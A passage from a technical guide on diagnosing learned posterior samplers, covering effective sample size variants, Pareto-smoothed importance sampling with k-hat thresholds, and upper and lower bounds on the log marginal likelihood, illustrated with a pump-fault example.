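With 1,000 draws, the pump's generic ESS is 749. But 749 exact posterior draws would estimate the harm probability with a standard error of 0.96 percentage points, and the weighted estimate's actual standard error is 1.8. The ESS formula assumes that v and (f − μ)² are uncorrelated, which is false here because a cracked shaft has both the largest weight and the chance of harm that is by far the furthest from the mean. The term the formula neglects is 2.4 times as large as the one it keeps.

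Agarwal and colleagues go back to the original ratio and estimate both variances from the weighted draws. For a single question their formula is

ESS for f = (sum of w̄ᵢ·(f(zᵢ) − μ̂)²) / (sum of w̄ᵢ²·(f(zᵢ) − μ̂)²)

This gives 0.0695 / 0.000318, or about 219, for the harm probability. The same 1,000 draws are equivalent to about 844 exact draws for the question "is a bearing worn?" and 635 for "is the mounting loose?". For several questions at once, Agarwal and colleagues replace the variances with determinants of covariance matrices, which also account for correlations between the answers.

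Other definitions of effective sample size give different numbers, so a report should include the formula it uses. Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by |f| before applying the generic formula. For the pump this gives about 30, which is roughly the number of draws that make up the answer. Vehtari and colleagues divide the unweighted variance of f among the proposal's draws by the squared standard error. This gives only about 49 because the network rarely draws a cracked shaft, so the chance of harm varies less among its draws than under the posterior. Of these figures, only 219 is the number of exact posterior draws that would give the same standard error.

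The generic figure can also be too low. Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a standard normal distribution using normal proposals that were either off-centre or too wide. When the proposal's centre is off by one standard deviation, the generic efficiency approaches 37% for large S, but the efficiency for the mean is only 18%. When the centre is right and the proposal is 1.5 times too wide, the generic efficiency is 83% and the efficiency for the mean is 129%. In the second case, the weighted draws estimate the mean better than the same number of exact draws, because more of them fall in the tails, where values affect the mean most. The generic formula cannot give an efficiency above 100%, because the effective sample size it computes never exceeds S.

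The checker can also use the ESS for the question to decide when to stop drawing. Agarwal and colleagues fix a tolerance in advance, as a fraction of the posterior standard deviation of f, and stop when the 95% interval is narrower than this tolerance. For a single question and a tolerance of 10%, this requires an ESS of 1,537. The engineer would need about 7,000 draws to reach it, and the interval would then be plus or minus 1.3 points. If the engineer had relied on the generic ESS, they would have stopped after about 2,050 draws.

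### Weights that judge themselves

Both kinds of ESS, like the standard error, come from the weights that the checker happened to get. If a batch contains few of the draws that matter, the estimate is wrong and the diagnostics improve. About 97% of batches of 1,000 from the pump's network contain between 11 and 29 cracked shafts. With the other two hypotheses in their usual proportion, those batches look like this:

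| Cracked shafts drawn | Estimated harm | Reported standard error | Generic ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7.3% | 1.4 points | 830 |
| 20 | 11.1% | 1.8 points | 749 |
| 29 | 14.6% | 2.0 points | 692 |

The first batch has the lowest estimate of harm, the smallest reported standard error and the highest ESS, but the true answer is 2.6 reported standard errors above its estimate.

Smaller batches can fail outright because they may contain no cracked shaft, which has a 13% chance of happening with 100 draws. The checker would then typically report a 2.3% chance of harm, with a standard error of 0.2 points and an ESS of 99 out of 100. The ESS for the harm question would be 92, so tailoring the ESS to the question doesn't protect against this failure. The estimate of p(x) would be only 8% too low.

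*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) demonstrated the problem with 100 coin tosses. The target was a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the proposal was a fair coin. Sequences with about 70 heads matter most, but a fair coin produces 70 or more heads in only about one of every 25,000 sets of 100 tosses. A typical sequence with 50 heads has a weight of 0.00016, when the average should be 1. Until sequences with about 70 heads are drawn, nearly all the weights are small, and so is their estimated variance. In the experiment, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from one draw to a million, even when the actual error was large.

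Chatterjee and Diaconis also proved that for any tolerance there is a number of draws, the same for every problem, by which a test based on the estimated variance will very probably have declared success. Some problems need far more draws than that, so the test cannot be reliable. The theorem is mainly of conceptual interest, since for a tolerance of 0.1 that number is about 2 × 10³⁰³ draws. The proof covers only the version of importance sampling that divides by a known p(x). They suspect that self-normalized diagnostics have the same flaw but did not prove it.

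Blechschmidt and colleagues describe the same weakness in the efficiency of trained networks. The estimate of ρ depends on rare draws with large weights, which a finite batch tends to miss, so the network usually looks better than it is. The estimated bound on the KL divergence can never exceed log S, however bad the network. Elvira and colleagues note that when the variance is infinite, the true ESS is zero, but the formula still returns at least 1. For these reasons, Ryder, Golightly and colleagues, who used a recurrent network as a proposal in *Black-box Variational Inference for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2018), looked for evidence specific to each problem besides the ESS.

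As an alternative, Chatterjee and Diaconis propose the largest single weight's share of the total weight, averaged over many repeated batches. They suggest treating S as large enough when this average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. For the pump, the average is about 0.044 with 100 draws, which fails, and 0.005 with 1,000, which passes. Repeating the batches matters because most batches of 100 contain a cracked shaft and so reveal its large weight. They also give a counterexample. If the proposal spreads evenly over N points and the target puts half its probability on one of them, the share looks small long before the draws are likely to include that point.

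The checker should record the ESS before resampling. Analysts often resample to turn weighted draws into ordinary ones, picking draws at random in proportion to their weights. The new weights are all equal, so the ESS computed from them is S, even if the new set is one draw copied S times.

### Rare events with high stakes

Suppose the pump's cracked shaft had a posterior probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 10%, and the network drew it 1 time in 10,000 while keeping the other two hypotheses in the right proportion to each other. The sample efficiency would be 99.2%, even though the network underestimates the probability of the most dangerous fault by a factor of ten. This is because an error in a small probability adds little to the chi-square divergence, however much the outcome matters.

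1,000 of these draws estimate the probability of a cracked shaft only about as precisely as 100 exact draws would, and there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 is a cracked shaft. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true probability would take about a million such draws.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a rule for the minimum number of draws. When the log weights are concentrated around their average, general questions need about exp(KL(p||q)) draws, which here is barely more than 1. To estimate the probability of a rare event with small relative error, the checker has to replace the posterior in that formula with the posterior given that the event occurs. The number then rises to 10,000, enough for the checker to expect to see one cracked shaft. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates this condition as requiring many more draws than the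 formula gives.

Even with a perfect network, the estimate of a small probability can have a large relative error. In another test by Elvira and colleagues, the proposal equals the target, so all weights are equal and the ESS is S by either definition. Yet the relative error of an estimated tail probability grows without limit as the event moves further into the tail. Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes 100 million exact draws. The tolerance in the stopping rule of Agarwal and colleagues can mislead in the same way. For a probability of 0.1%, an interval that meets the 10% tolerance may still be more than 0.3 percentage points wide. When the stakes are high, the checker should set the tolerance as a fraction of the answer and report how many draws in the batch contain the dangerous event.

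If the checker knows which hypotheses are dangerous, it can draw them deliberately. Chatterjee and Diaconis credit Hesterberg with adding a component to the proposal to sample more often where f is large. In the original pump example, the engineer could toss a fair coin before each draw to decide whether to use the network or pick a cracked shaft. The combined proposal has probabilities of 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51, and the weights use these probabilities instead of the network's. With 1,000 draws, the standard error on the harm probability falls from 1.8 to 0.5 points, and the ESS for that question rises to about 2,770, although the generic ESS falls from 749 to 591. In the rarer version, 1,000 such draws reduce the relative error on the probability of a cracked shaft to 6%.

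These weights no longer measure the network alone, so the checker needs a separate batch of draws from only the network to evaluate it. The method also requires someone to have thought of the cracked shaft.

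## Smoothing the largest weights and reading the Pareto k-hat

The standard error and the effective sample size both depend on the average of the squared weights. That average can be infinite when the tails of the network's distribution fall off faster than the posterior's. A few draws then largely determine the answer, and the usual formulas give no sensible estimate of the error. Pareto smoothing reduces the influence of those draws and yields k-hat, a number that indicates whether the result is usable.

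### How a few weights can ruin an estimate

Suppose z is the time in hours until a machine fails, and the posterior is exponential with a mean of one hour, so p(z | x) = e^(−z). The network also draws from an exponential distribution, but its mean is only 20 minutes: q(z | x) = 3e^(−3z). To keep the arithmetic simple, let p(x) = 1. The weight of a draw is then

w = e^(−z) / (3e^(−3z)) = e^(2z) / 3

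The weights average 1, as they should. But the average of their squares over the network's draws is

∫ (e^(4z) / 9) · 3e^(−3z) dz = (1/3) ∫ e^z dz

which is infinite. The same happens whenever the network's mean is half the posterior's or less.

Failure times above 4.6 hours have a posterior probability of 1%, but the network produces one only about once in a million draws. About 99 of 100 batches of 10,000 draws contain no such time, so the checker estimates the probability of these times as zero. In the remaining batch, a single draw has a weight of at least 3,300. That draw raises the estimate of p(x) by about a third and puts the estimated probability of a failure time above 4.6 hours at 25% or more.

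In this example, the diagnostics keep changing as the number of draws S increases. The average squared weight in a typical batch grows with the cube root of S, so taking a hundred times as many draws reduces the sample efficiency by a factor of nearly five.

### The smoothing algorithm

The simplest remedy is to cap the weights. In 2008, Ionides proposed reducing every weight above √S times the average weight to that limit, where S is the number of draws. This makes the variance finite but introduces bias. With 10,000 draws from the network above, the limit is about 100, and the cap removes 3.8% of the total weight on average, all of it from late failures.

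Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) uses the shape of the tail instead of a universal limit. It relies on a result that Pickands published in 1975: above a high cutoff u, the tails of most familiar continuous distributions resemble a generalized Pareto distribution, for which

P(w > t, given w > u) = (1 + k(t − u)/σ)^(−1/k)

Here σ sets the scale and k the shape of the tail, with larger k meaning more extreme values. In the failure-time example the tail has exactly this form, with k = 2/3. The procedure that Vehtari and colleagues give in the 2024 journal version is as follows:

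1. Sort the S weights and set the tail size M to the smaller of 0.2S and 3√S, rounded down.
2. Take the largest weight outside this tail as the cutoff u.
3. Fit k and σ to the M tail weights with a fast approximate Bayesian method by Zhang and Stephens. Then pull the fitted k towards 0.5 by replacing it with (M·k + 5)/(M + 10). The result is k-hat.
4. Replace the j-th smallest of the M tail weights with u + (σ/k)·[(1 − (j − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1].
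5. If a replacement exceeds the largest raw weight, reduce it to that weight.
6. Compare k-hat with the smaller of 1 − 1/log₁₀ S and 0.7. If it is larger, treat the estimates as unreliable.

The values in step 4 approximate the expected order statistics of the fitted distribution, which are the averages that the smallest tail weight, the second smallest, and so on would have over many batches. The draws stay the same, and the checker uses the new weights to compute the self-normalized estimate and its standard error.

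With 10,000 draws of the failure time, M is 300. If the fit recovers the true tail, smoothing sets the largest weight to about 246 and the next to about 118. An outlying weight of 3,300 would therefore shrink to roughly 246, or somewhat more because it also affects the fit. The pull of k towards 0.5 matters only for small batches. It lowers a fitted k of 0.8 to 0.7 with 100 draws and 20 tail weights, but only to 0.79 with 10,000 draws.

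The checker must fit the Pareto distribution to the largest weights themselves, not their logarithms. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave researchers, describes a fit to the logarithm of the largest weights, typically the top 20%. The logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential tail, for which k is zero. Following that description literally would therefore give a k-hat near zero, however heavy the tail of the weights was.

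### How well smoothing works

Vehtari and colleagues compared the three methods on exponential targets and proposals, with 1,000 simulations for each of six proposals. PSIS always had a smaller typical error than the raw weights. The only case they found where capping was slightly better than PSIS was at intermediate sample sizes with k = 0.5, where a limit of √S happens to suit the weights perfectly. For the network with a mean of 20 minutes, PSIS had less bias than capping and slightly more variance. Capping can also fail when one enormous weight raises the average, and therefore the limit, so much that other large weights fall below the limit.

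Another test used a posterior with 400 dimensions, from a model of the distribution of galaxy data. Weighting draws from a skewed Gaussian approximation took 1.3 seconds, while MCMC took about half an hour. Over 1,000 repetitions, the raw weights gave erratic estimates, but the smoothed weights gave estimates close to the MCMC result with as few as 100 draws. The average k-hat was 0.43 with 100 draws and 0.55 with 10,000.

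Smoothing makes the estimate of p(x) slightly biased, but the bias disappears as S grows because the tail becomes a smaller share of the draws. Vehtari and colleagues proved that the estimate converges and its variance goes to zero, under the simplifying assumption that k and σ are fixed in advance. It is still not known whether the error follows a normal distribution in the limit. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) extends the idea by modelling the whole distribution of the weights, including the many smaller ones that PSIS leaves unchanged.

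### What k measures

The average of w^m over the network's draws is finite when m is below 1/k and infinite when m is above it, so the variance is finite for k below 0.5. At k = 0.7, only powers up to about 1.4 have a finite average. The true k cannot exceed 1, because the average weight is p(x), which is finite. The estimate can exceed 1 when the weights seen so far look like they come from a distribution with no finite average. A negative k means that the weights have an upper bound.

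Yao and colleagues translate this into a statement about the distance between the posterior and its approximation. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(p||q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log ∫ p(z | x)^α · q(z | x)^(1−α) dz

For positive k, the Rényi divergence D_α(p||q) is finite for orders α below 1/k and infinite above. As α approaches 1 it becomes KL(p||q), and at α = 2 it equals log ρ, where ρ − 1 is the chi-square divergence. For k above 0.5, ρ is therefore infinite and the sample efficiency tends to zero as S grows. In the failure-time example, KL(p||q) is only 0.90 nats but the divergence is finite only for orders below 1.5, so a modest forward KL does not guarantee that the weights have finite variance.

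The sample efficiency is harder to estimate than the corrected answer. It depends on the average squared weight, and the variance of that average is finite only if w⁴ has a finite average, which requires k below 0.25. In the 2022 slides *Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates*, Vehtari gives a looser requirement of 2.8 finite moments, or k below about 0.36, for practical sample sizes with smoothing. With a k-hat of 0.6, the checker may get a usable answer but quite different efficiency estimates from one batch to the next.

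### Required draws and thresholds

The working rules follow from how large the weights in a batch are likely to be. If the tail has shape k, the largest of S weights is typically proportional to S^k. Smoothing has roughly the same effect as cutting the tail off there, and the part of the average weight beyond that point is proportional to S^(k−1). When k is clearly above 0.5, the random scatter of the estimate shrinks at this rate too. Setting S^(k−1) to 10% gives the minimum number of draws:

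S = 10^(1/(1−k))

Solving for k gives 1 − 1/log₁₀ S as the largest value for which S draws are enough. Vehtari and colleagues call the 10% an ad hoc choice, which they supported with simulations, and intend the formula only as a guide to the order of magnitude. Halving the error requires 2^(1/(1−k)) times as many draws.

| k | Minimum draws | Increase in draws that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
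| 0.5 | 100 | about 4 times |
| 0.7 | about 2,200 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | about 1,000 times |

Near k = 1, the logarithm of the minimum number of draws grows at the same rate as KL(p||q), which matches Chatterjee and Diaconis's finding that the required sample size grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Vehtari and colleagues roughly estimate the effective sample size of S draws as S/10^(k/(1−k)), which is only 10 at the minimum, whatever the value of k.

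The threshold in step 6 also has an upper limit of 0.7, which applies at any sample size:

| Draws, S | Tail weights, M | 1 − 1/log₁₀ S | Threshold for k-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 | 134 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 948 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The limit on k-hat is about 0.7 because above that the estimate's bias outweighs its scatter, and the standard error measures only scatter. With 100,000 draws and a k-hat of 0.75, the estimate may well be accurate, but the checker can't rely on its standard error.

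Vehtari and colleagues tested this on models that predict the levels of 105 proteins in breast tumours. They used weights to approximate how well each model would predict a tumour left out of the data. When k-hat was above 0.5, they also refitted the model without that tumour and compared the results. The standard errors were accurate when k-hat was below 0.7 and too small when it was higher.

Older publications use fixed bands, in which a k-hat below 0.5 is "good" and one between 0.5 and 0.7 is "ok". The R package loo replaced these bands with the present rule in February 2024, according to the release notes in Stan's *loo 2.10.1*. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the new rule, while *Reconstructing and resampling* still gives the old bands. The difference matters most for small batches. For example, a k-hat of 0.6 from 100 draws was acceptable under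 the old rule but fails under the new one, so a report should state S along with k-hat. If the draws come from MCMC and are correlated, using the nominal S makes the threshold too lenient when the effective number of draws is below about 2,200, according to R Documentation's *pareto-k-diagnostic*.

k-hat is itself an estimate. By the standard large-sample formula its error is about (1 + k)/√M, or 0.1 for a k of 0.7 and 10,000 draws, so values of 0.68 and 0.72 are practically the same result. The checker can repeat the calculation on fresh batches to see how much it varies.

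Errors in the joint can also affect k-hat, for example when the likelihood requires solving differential equations numerically. In *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference*, Timonen, Siccha and colleagues (2022) sample with a fast, rough solver and compute the weights with a more accurate one. They then increase the second solver's accuracy until its solutions stop changing, and check whether k-hat also stabilizes. Someone checking a learned sampler can do the same before attributing a high k-hat to the network.

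### Bounded weights in many dimensions

Practitioners often recommend drawing from a distribution with heavier tails than the posterior, so that the weights are bounded and have finite variance. Vehtari and colleagues tested whether this is enough. Their target was a standard normal, and their proposal was a Student-t with 7 degrees of freedom and the same variance in each dimension. They took 10,000 draws and increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024.

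The true k is negative at every dimension, but k-hat rose above zero, then above 0.7 and eventually above 1 as the dimension grew. By 128 dimensions, only a few of the 10,000 draws had weights noticeably different from zero. By 512, the error shrank only as S^(−1/4), so halving it would take 16 times as many draws. At 1,024 dimensions, the upper bound on the weights was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, and the largest weight in the batch was far below it. The bound therefore made no practical difference, and the estimates behaved as if the variance were infinite.

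k-hat can detect this because it describes the tail as it appears in the batch, which may differ from the tail in the limit. The same property makes it depend on S. In a one-dimensional test, Vehtari and colleagues used three pairs of distributions, each with a proposal that was off-centre and too narrow. With 100 draws the k-hats were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.64. As the number of draws increased towards 100,000, the first stayed at 0.66, the second fell to 0.47 and the third to −0.28, because the third pair's weights had a bound that the larger batches reached. A high k-hat from a small batch can therefore improve with more draws, but the checker should not assume that it will.

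### Judging variational approximations

Yao and colleagues used k-hat to judge variational inference, in which an optimizer fits a simple distribution to the posterior of one dataset. Their approximations were Gaussians with independent variables. The k-hat calculation is the same for an inference network.

k-hat has two advantages over the ELBO, the usual measure of progress in training. Multiplying the joint by an unknown constant does not affect it. Nor does expressing z in other variables, such as logarithms, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor and leaves their ratio alone. A provider therefore cannot improve k-hat by relabelling the variables of a finished network.

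A high k-hat can also be a sign that training stopped too early. In a linear regression with 100 coefficients, k-hat was 4.4 when the optimizer stopped at the default tolerance of 10⁻² for the relative change in the ELBO, and 0.61 when the tolerance was 10⁻⁵. In a logistic regression, Yao and colleagues made the predictors increasingly correlated, which made the posterior harder to approximate. K-hat rose, but the approximation's predictions on test data improved because correlated predictors made prediction easier. The gap between the approximation's predictive score and the true posterior's widened sharply at a k-hat of about 0.7.

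Choosing different variables before fitting can help, because it changes which posteriors the approximation can represent. In one example, Yao and colleagues estimated the effect of a treatment in each of eight schools, together with the spread of those effects. The effects must lie close together when the spread is small but can differ widely when it is large. An approximation made of independent Gaussians cannot represent this dependence, and its k-hat was 1.00. They then expressed each school's effect as its distance from the overall mean, in units of the spread. Fitting the approximation to these variables reduced k-hat to 0.64 and brought the estimates much closer to the true posterior.

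Yao and colleagues advise against computing k-hat for one school's effect alone, even if a checker is interested only in that school. They proved that if some power of the joint distribution's weights has a finite average, the same power of each single variable's weights does too. A single variable's k is therefore never larger than the joint k and is usually smaller. In the first eight-schools fit, the k-hats for the individual effects were misleadingly small because the approximation was too wide for every school, and excess width keeps the weights low. Computing a single variable's k-hat also requires that variable's true posterior density, which is rarely available.

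A high joint k-hat doesn't mean that every estimate is bad. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) also makes this point and notes that k-hat tends to rise with the number of dimensions. To test point estimates separately, Yao and colleagues adapted the calibration test on simulated data to check whether the true values fell symmetrically around the approximation's centre. In the eight-schools fit with a k-hat of 1.00, the estimate for the first school passed this test.

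Like the original test, this one measures only average performance, so an approximation can pass it and still be wrong for the observed data. In one of the paper's examples, a leukaemia dataset with 7,129 features and 72 observations, k-hat was 9.8. The coefficient of one feature passed the test because its prior is symmetric around zero and the approximation was mostly a spike at zero, but the approximation strongly underestimated that coefficient for the real data. Anyone who wants to use a point estimate despite a high k-hat therefore needs evidence about the specific observation, such as a long MCMC run.

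### A k-hat for each question

The error in a weighted average of f(z) depends on the tails of both w and w·f(z). Vehtari and colleagues fit both ends of w·f(z), since f can be negative, and take the larger k-hat. The larger of that value and the ordinary k-hat for w indicates how reliable the average is.

In the exponential example with a network whose mean is half the posterior's, 100,000 draws gave an average k-hat of 0.50 for p(x), 0.62 for the mean of z and 0.76 for the mean of z², so the draws are good enough for the first two estimates but not for the third. All three tails have the same k in the limit, because z² grows only with the square of log w, but 100,000 draws are too few to show this.

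Vehtari and colleagues advise against smoothing w·f(z). If the numerator and denominator of the self-normalized estimate use separately smoothed weights, the mismatch can add a noticeable error. The checker should smooth w once and use the smoothed weights for every f.

For a yes-or-no question, f is 0 or 1, so w·f(z) never exceeds w and the ordinary k-hat also covers the upper tail of w·f(z). But a low k-hat doesn't ensure a small relative error for a rare event. If a dangerous fault never appears among the draws, its weight can't affect the Pareto fit.

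### A thick tail that looks thin

The estimated variance can mislead, so Chatterjee and Diaconis asked for a diagnostic that is not itself an importance sampling estimate, and Vehtari and colleagues offer k-hat as one. K-hat would work in the example with 100 coin tosses. The log weights have a standard deviation of about 4.2, so even among the largest of 10,000 weights, each distinct value is often several times the next one down. The fitted k is therefore well above 1, although the estimated variance looks harmless.

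K-hat also fails on the counterexample to their own diagnostic, the largest weight's share of the total. The proposal is uniform over N points, and the target puts slightly more than half of its probability on one of them. That point has a weight of (N + 1)/2, and every other point has a weight of 0.5. With a million points, 1,000 draws have a 99.9% chance of missing the heavy point. If they miss it, all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 1,000 and the tail looks as thin as possible. But the estimate of p(x) is half the true value, and the sample doesn't include the most probable explanation.

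Vehtari and colleagues accept that such cases can exist, but call them artificial. They had not observed this behaviour in any of their simulations or applications, except with very small S. Their experience doesn't guarantee that it won't occur elsewhere, and most of their examples pair smooth distributions whose weights grow gradually. A batch from such a pair usually contains some moderately large weights even if it misses the largest, and k-hat can extrapolate from them. In the counterexample, no weights fall between 0.5 and about 500,000. A network that leaves out a separate mode of the posterior can produce the same kind of gap.

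## Bounding the log marginal likelihood from below and above

Draws from the true posterior can reveal regions that the network never samples, which the effective sample size and k-hat miss because they depend on the network's own draws. The average log weight is at most log p(x) over the network's draws and at least log p(x) over posterior draws, and the gap between the two averages measures the network's error. However, exact posterior draws are usually available only for simulated observations, so conclusions about real data need further assumptions.

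### Two averages of the log weight

The joint equals p(x) times the posterior, so the logarithm of a weight is

log w = log p(x) + log [p(z | x) / q(z | x)]

Averaging this over the network's draws gives the identity behind the ELBO, and averaging it over posterior draws gives a second one:

average of log w over the network's draws = log p(x) − KL(q||p)

average of log w over posterior draws = log p(x) + KL(p||q)

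Since KL(p||q) cannot be negative, the second average is an upper bound on log p(x), called the evidence upper bound (EUBO). The gap between the two bounds is KL(q||p) + KL(p||q), the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero only when the network matches the posterior. Because log p(x) cancels, the checker can measure the gap without knowing p(x), and a constant factor missing from the joint does not change the result.

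In the pump example, the log weights are −2.457 for a loose mounting, −2.234 for a worn bearing and −0.693 for a cracked shaft. Their average is −2.359 under the network's probabilities and −2.213 under the posterior's. The true log marginal likelihood, log 0.10 = −2.303, lies between the two. The averages differ by 0.146 nats, and almost nine tenths of that difference comes from the cracked shaft.

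Two Gaussians of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart have a Jeffreys divergence of 1 nat. By Pinsker's inequality, the network's probability for any event differs from the posterior's by at most half the square root of the gap. For the pump, that limit is 19 percentage points, and the largest actual difference is 10.

### More draws on each side

Averaging several weights before taking the logarithm tightens both bounds. For the lower one, the checker takes K draws from the network and computes the logarithm of their average weight. For the upper one, it replaces one of the K draws with an exact posterior draw and does the same. Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*, trace the lower version to Burda and colleagues (2016) and the upper one to Sobolev and Vetrov (2019). For the pump,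 the expected values are:

| Draws, K | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.359 | −2.213 | 0.146 |
| 2 | −2.344 | −2.246 | 0.098 |
| 10 | −2.316 | −2.287 | 0.029 |
| 100 | −2.304 | −2.301 | 0.003 |

The gap equals the Jeffreys divergence between the network and the posterior only when K = 1. With more draws, it describes how precisely the weighted draws determine log p(x), and it shrinks as K grows even though the network stays the same. A report that gives a small gap should therefore also give K.

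With a poor network, extra draws help much less. Brekelmans and colleagues proved that using K draws can lower the upper bound by at most log K. If KL(p||q) is 20 nats, 1,000 draws can reduce that gap by at most 6.9 nats, and closing it would take at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, draws. The lower bound has no such cap, but the exponential sample-size rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis still applies to it.

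### How far an estimate can stray

These bounds hold on average, and a single batch can land on the wrong side. The average weight is never negative and has expected value p(x), so Markov's inequality limits how often it can be much too large:

P(log p̂(x) > log p(x) + b) < e^(−b)

The estimate has a less than 5% chance of exceeding the truth by 3 nats or more, and a less than 0.7% chance of exceeding it by 5 nats or more. An estimate with this property that also lies below the truth on average is called a stochastic lower bound. In the pump example, an estimate from a single draw is 1.61 nats too high when the draw is a cracked shaft. This happens 2% of the time, while the inequality allows up to 20%. Taking the smallest of several independent estimates strengthens the guarantee. With three estimates, the smallest has a less than 5% chance of exceeding the truth by 1 nat or more.

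The upper bound comes from applying the same argument to 1/w. Over posterior draws, 1/w has mean 1/p(x), so the resulting estimate of log p(x) falls b nats below the true value with probability less than e^(−b).

Neither inequality limits how far its bound can be from the true log p(x). Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, point out that an unbiased estimate of p(x) can be far too low almost every time, with rare, enormous values bringing the average up to p(x). A lower bound alone therefore doesn't show how far it is below the true value.

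### Exact draws from simulated data

A program can simulate from the model by drawing z from the prior and then x from the likelihood. The pair has density p(z) · p(x | z), which equals p(x) · p(z | x), the density it would have if x were drawn first and z were then drawn from the posterior for that x. The z that produced a simulated x is therefore an exact posterior draw.

Suppose an engineer simulates a million pumps, and about 100,000 of them show the observed vibration. Of those, about 60% have a loose mounting, 30% a worn bearing and 10% a cracked shaft. Picking one of these 100,000 pumps at random and looking up its simulated fault gives an exact draw from the posterior. The engineer can't look up a real pump's fault this way, because it isn't recorded.

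Each simulated x supplies one exact draw. A checker could start an MCMC chain from it to get more, but they would be correlated with the first. It is usually simpler to use many simulated observations:

1. Simulate a pair (z, x) from the model.
2. Compute log w at the simulated z. This is the upper estimate for that x.
3. Draw a new z from the network for the same x and compute its log weight. This is the lower estimate.
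4. Repeat for many pairs and average the differences between the upper and lower estimates.

The result estimates the Jeffreys divergence, averaged over the observations that the model generates. If every observation behaved like the pump's vibration, 1,000 pairs would estimate the gap of 0.146 with a standard error of about 0.018. Small batches are risky because the cracked shaft accounts for most of the gap but appears in only one exact draw in ten, so it can easily be absent.

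A provider who used neural posterior estimation has already computed most of the average upper bound, which is the training loss plus the average log joint. The checker should still simulate new pairs, because the network may fit its training pairs better than new ones.

The average gap may hide a failure on the kind of observation the checker cares about. One remedy is to keep only simulated observations that resemble the real one, though this requires more simulation.

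### When the bounds cross

If the simulator and the joint density disagree, the supposed exact draws come from some other distribution, r. The average log weight over them is then

log p(x) + KL(r||q) − KL(r||p)

This is the upper bound when r is the posterior and the lower bound when r is q. For any other r, the value can be above or below the true log marginal likelihood. An upper estimate clearly below the lower one therefore indicates an error in the code or in the assumed model.

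While testing WebPPL, a language for writing probabilistic models, Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016, *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*) found that their upper estimates were well below their lower ones. They traced the contradiction to a subtle bug in how WebPPL drew from multivariate Gaussian distributions. A checker could catch a mismatch between the provider's simulator and the agreed joint in the same way. Bounds in the right order don't rule out such a mismatch, however, because a large KL(r||q) can hide it.

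### Annealed importance sampling

When the network is far from the posterior, a series of small steps gives much tighter bounds than independent draws. Annealed importance sampling (AIS), which Neal published in 2001, moves each draw through a sequence of intermediate distributions. If the sequence starts at the network, these are proportional to

q(z | x)^(1−β) · p(x, z)^β

where β rises from 0 to 1. In the pump example, the distribution at β = 0.5 gives a cracked shaft a probability of 4.6%, between the network's 2% and the posterior's 10%. A run works as follows:

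1. Draw z from the network and set the log weight to zero.
2. Increase β slightly and add that increase times log [p(x, z) / q(z | x)] to the log weight.
3. Move z with an MCMC step designed for the intermediate distribution at the new β.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The final weight has expected value p(x) however well the MCMC steps explore, because AIS is importance sampling applied to the whole path, with the intermediate states as internal variables. Its log weight is therefore a stochastic lower bound on log p(x), and poor exploration only makes the bound looser.

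Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams start from the prior instead of the network's distribution q, so each step adds the increase in β times the log-likelihood to the log weight. Starting from the prior is safer if the checker suspects that q misses part of the posterior, because wherever q is zero, every intermediate distribution that starts from q is also zero until the last step.

Brekelmans and colleagues calculated how fast the gap between the bounds shrinks. With T evenly spaced steps and MCMC moves that explore each intermediate distribution perfectly, the gap is the Jeffreys divergence between the starting distribution and the posterior, divided by T. Ten steps would reduce the pump's gap to 0.015 nats, about half the gap with ten independent draws. The advantage grows with the size of the problem. For a Jeffreys divergence of 100 nats, 100 steps would reduce the gap to 1 nat, whereas 100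 independent draws would lower the upper bound by at most 4.6 nats. Real MCMC moves are imperfect, so the actual gap will be larger.

The steps must run one after another, but separate runs can proceed in parallel. Brekelmans and colleagues recommend doing as many parallel runs as the hardware can handle, then using the remaining computation for more steps.

### Running the steps in reverse

To get the upper bound, the checker starts from an exact posterior draw and lowers β from 1 to 0, taking the same kinds of steps in reverse order. The weight of the reverse run has mean 1/p(x), so its negative logarithm is a stochastic upper bound on log p(x). Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams call the combination of forward and reverse runs bidirectional Monte Carlo. Both bounds converge to log p(x) as the number of steps grows. Once they agree to within about 1 nat, the tail inequalities imply that an error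 of more than a few nats is very unlikely.

The harmonic mean estimator is an older method that goes from the posterior to the prior in one step. It has a bad reputation because the two distributions are usually very different. When the posterior draws are only approximate, it is also no longer an upper bound and can be too low if the sampler missed an important mode.

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams give an intuitive reason why the upper bound is harder. We can show that p(x) is large by finding explanations with high joint density, but to show that it is small we have to show that no others exist. An exact posterior draw helps because it would probably be one of those others if they held much of the probability.

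A tight pair of bounds also separates the two kinds of error that the Jeffreys divergence adds together. On average, the reverse-run bound exceeds the network's ELBO by at least KL(q||p), and the network's EUBO exceeds the forward-run bound by at least KL(p||q). For the pump, these differences would approach 0.056 and 0.09 nats as the bounds tighten.

### Testing estimators against a known answer

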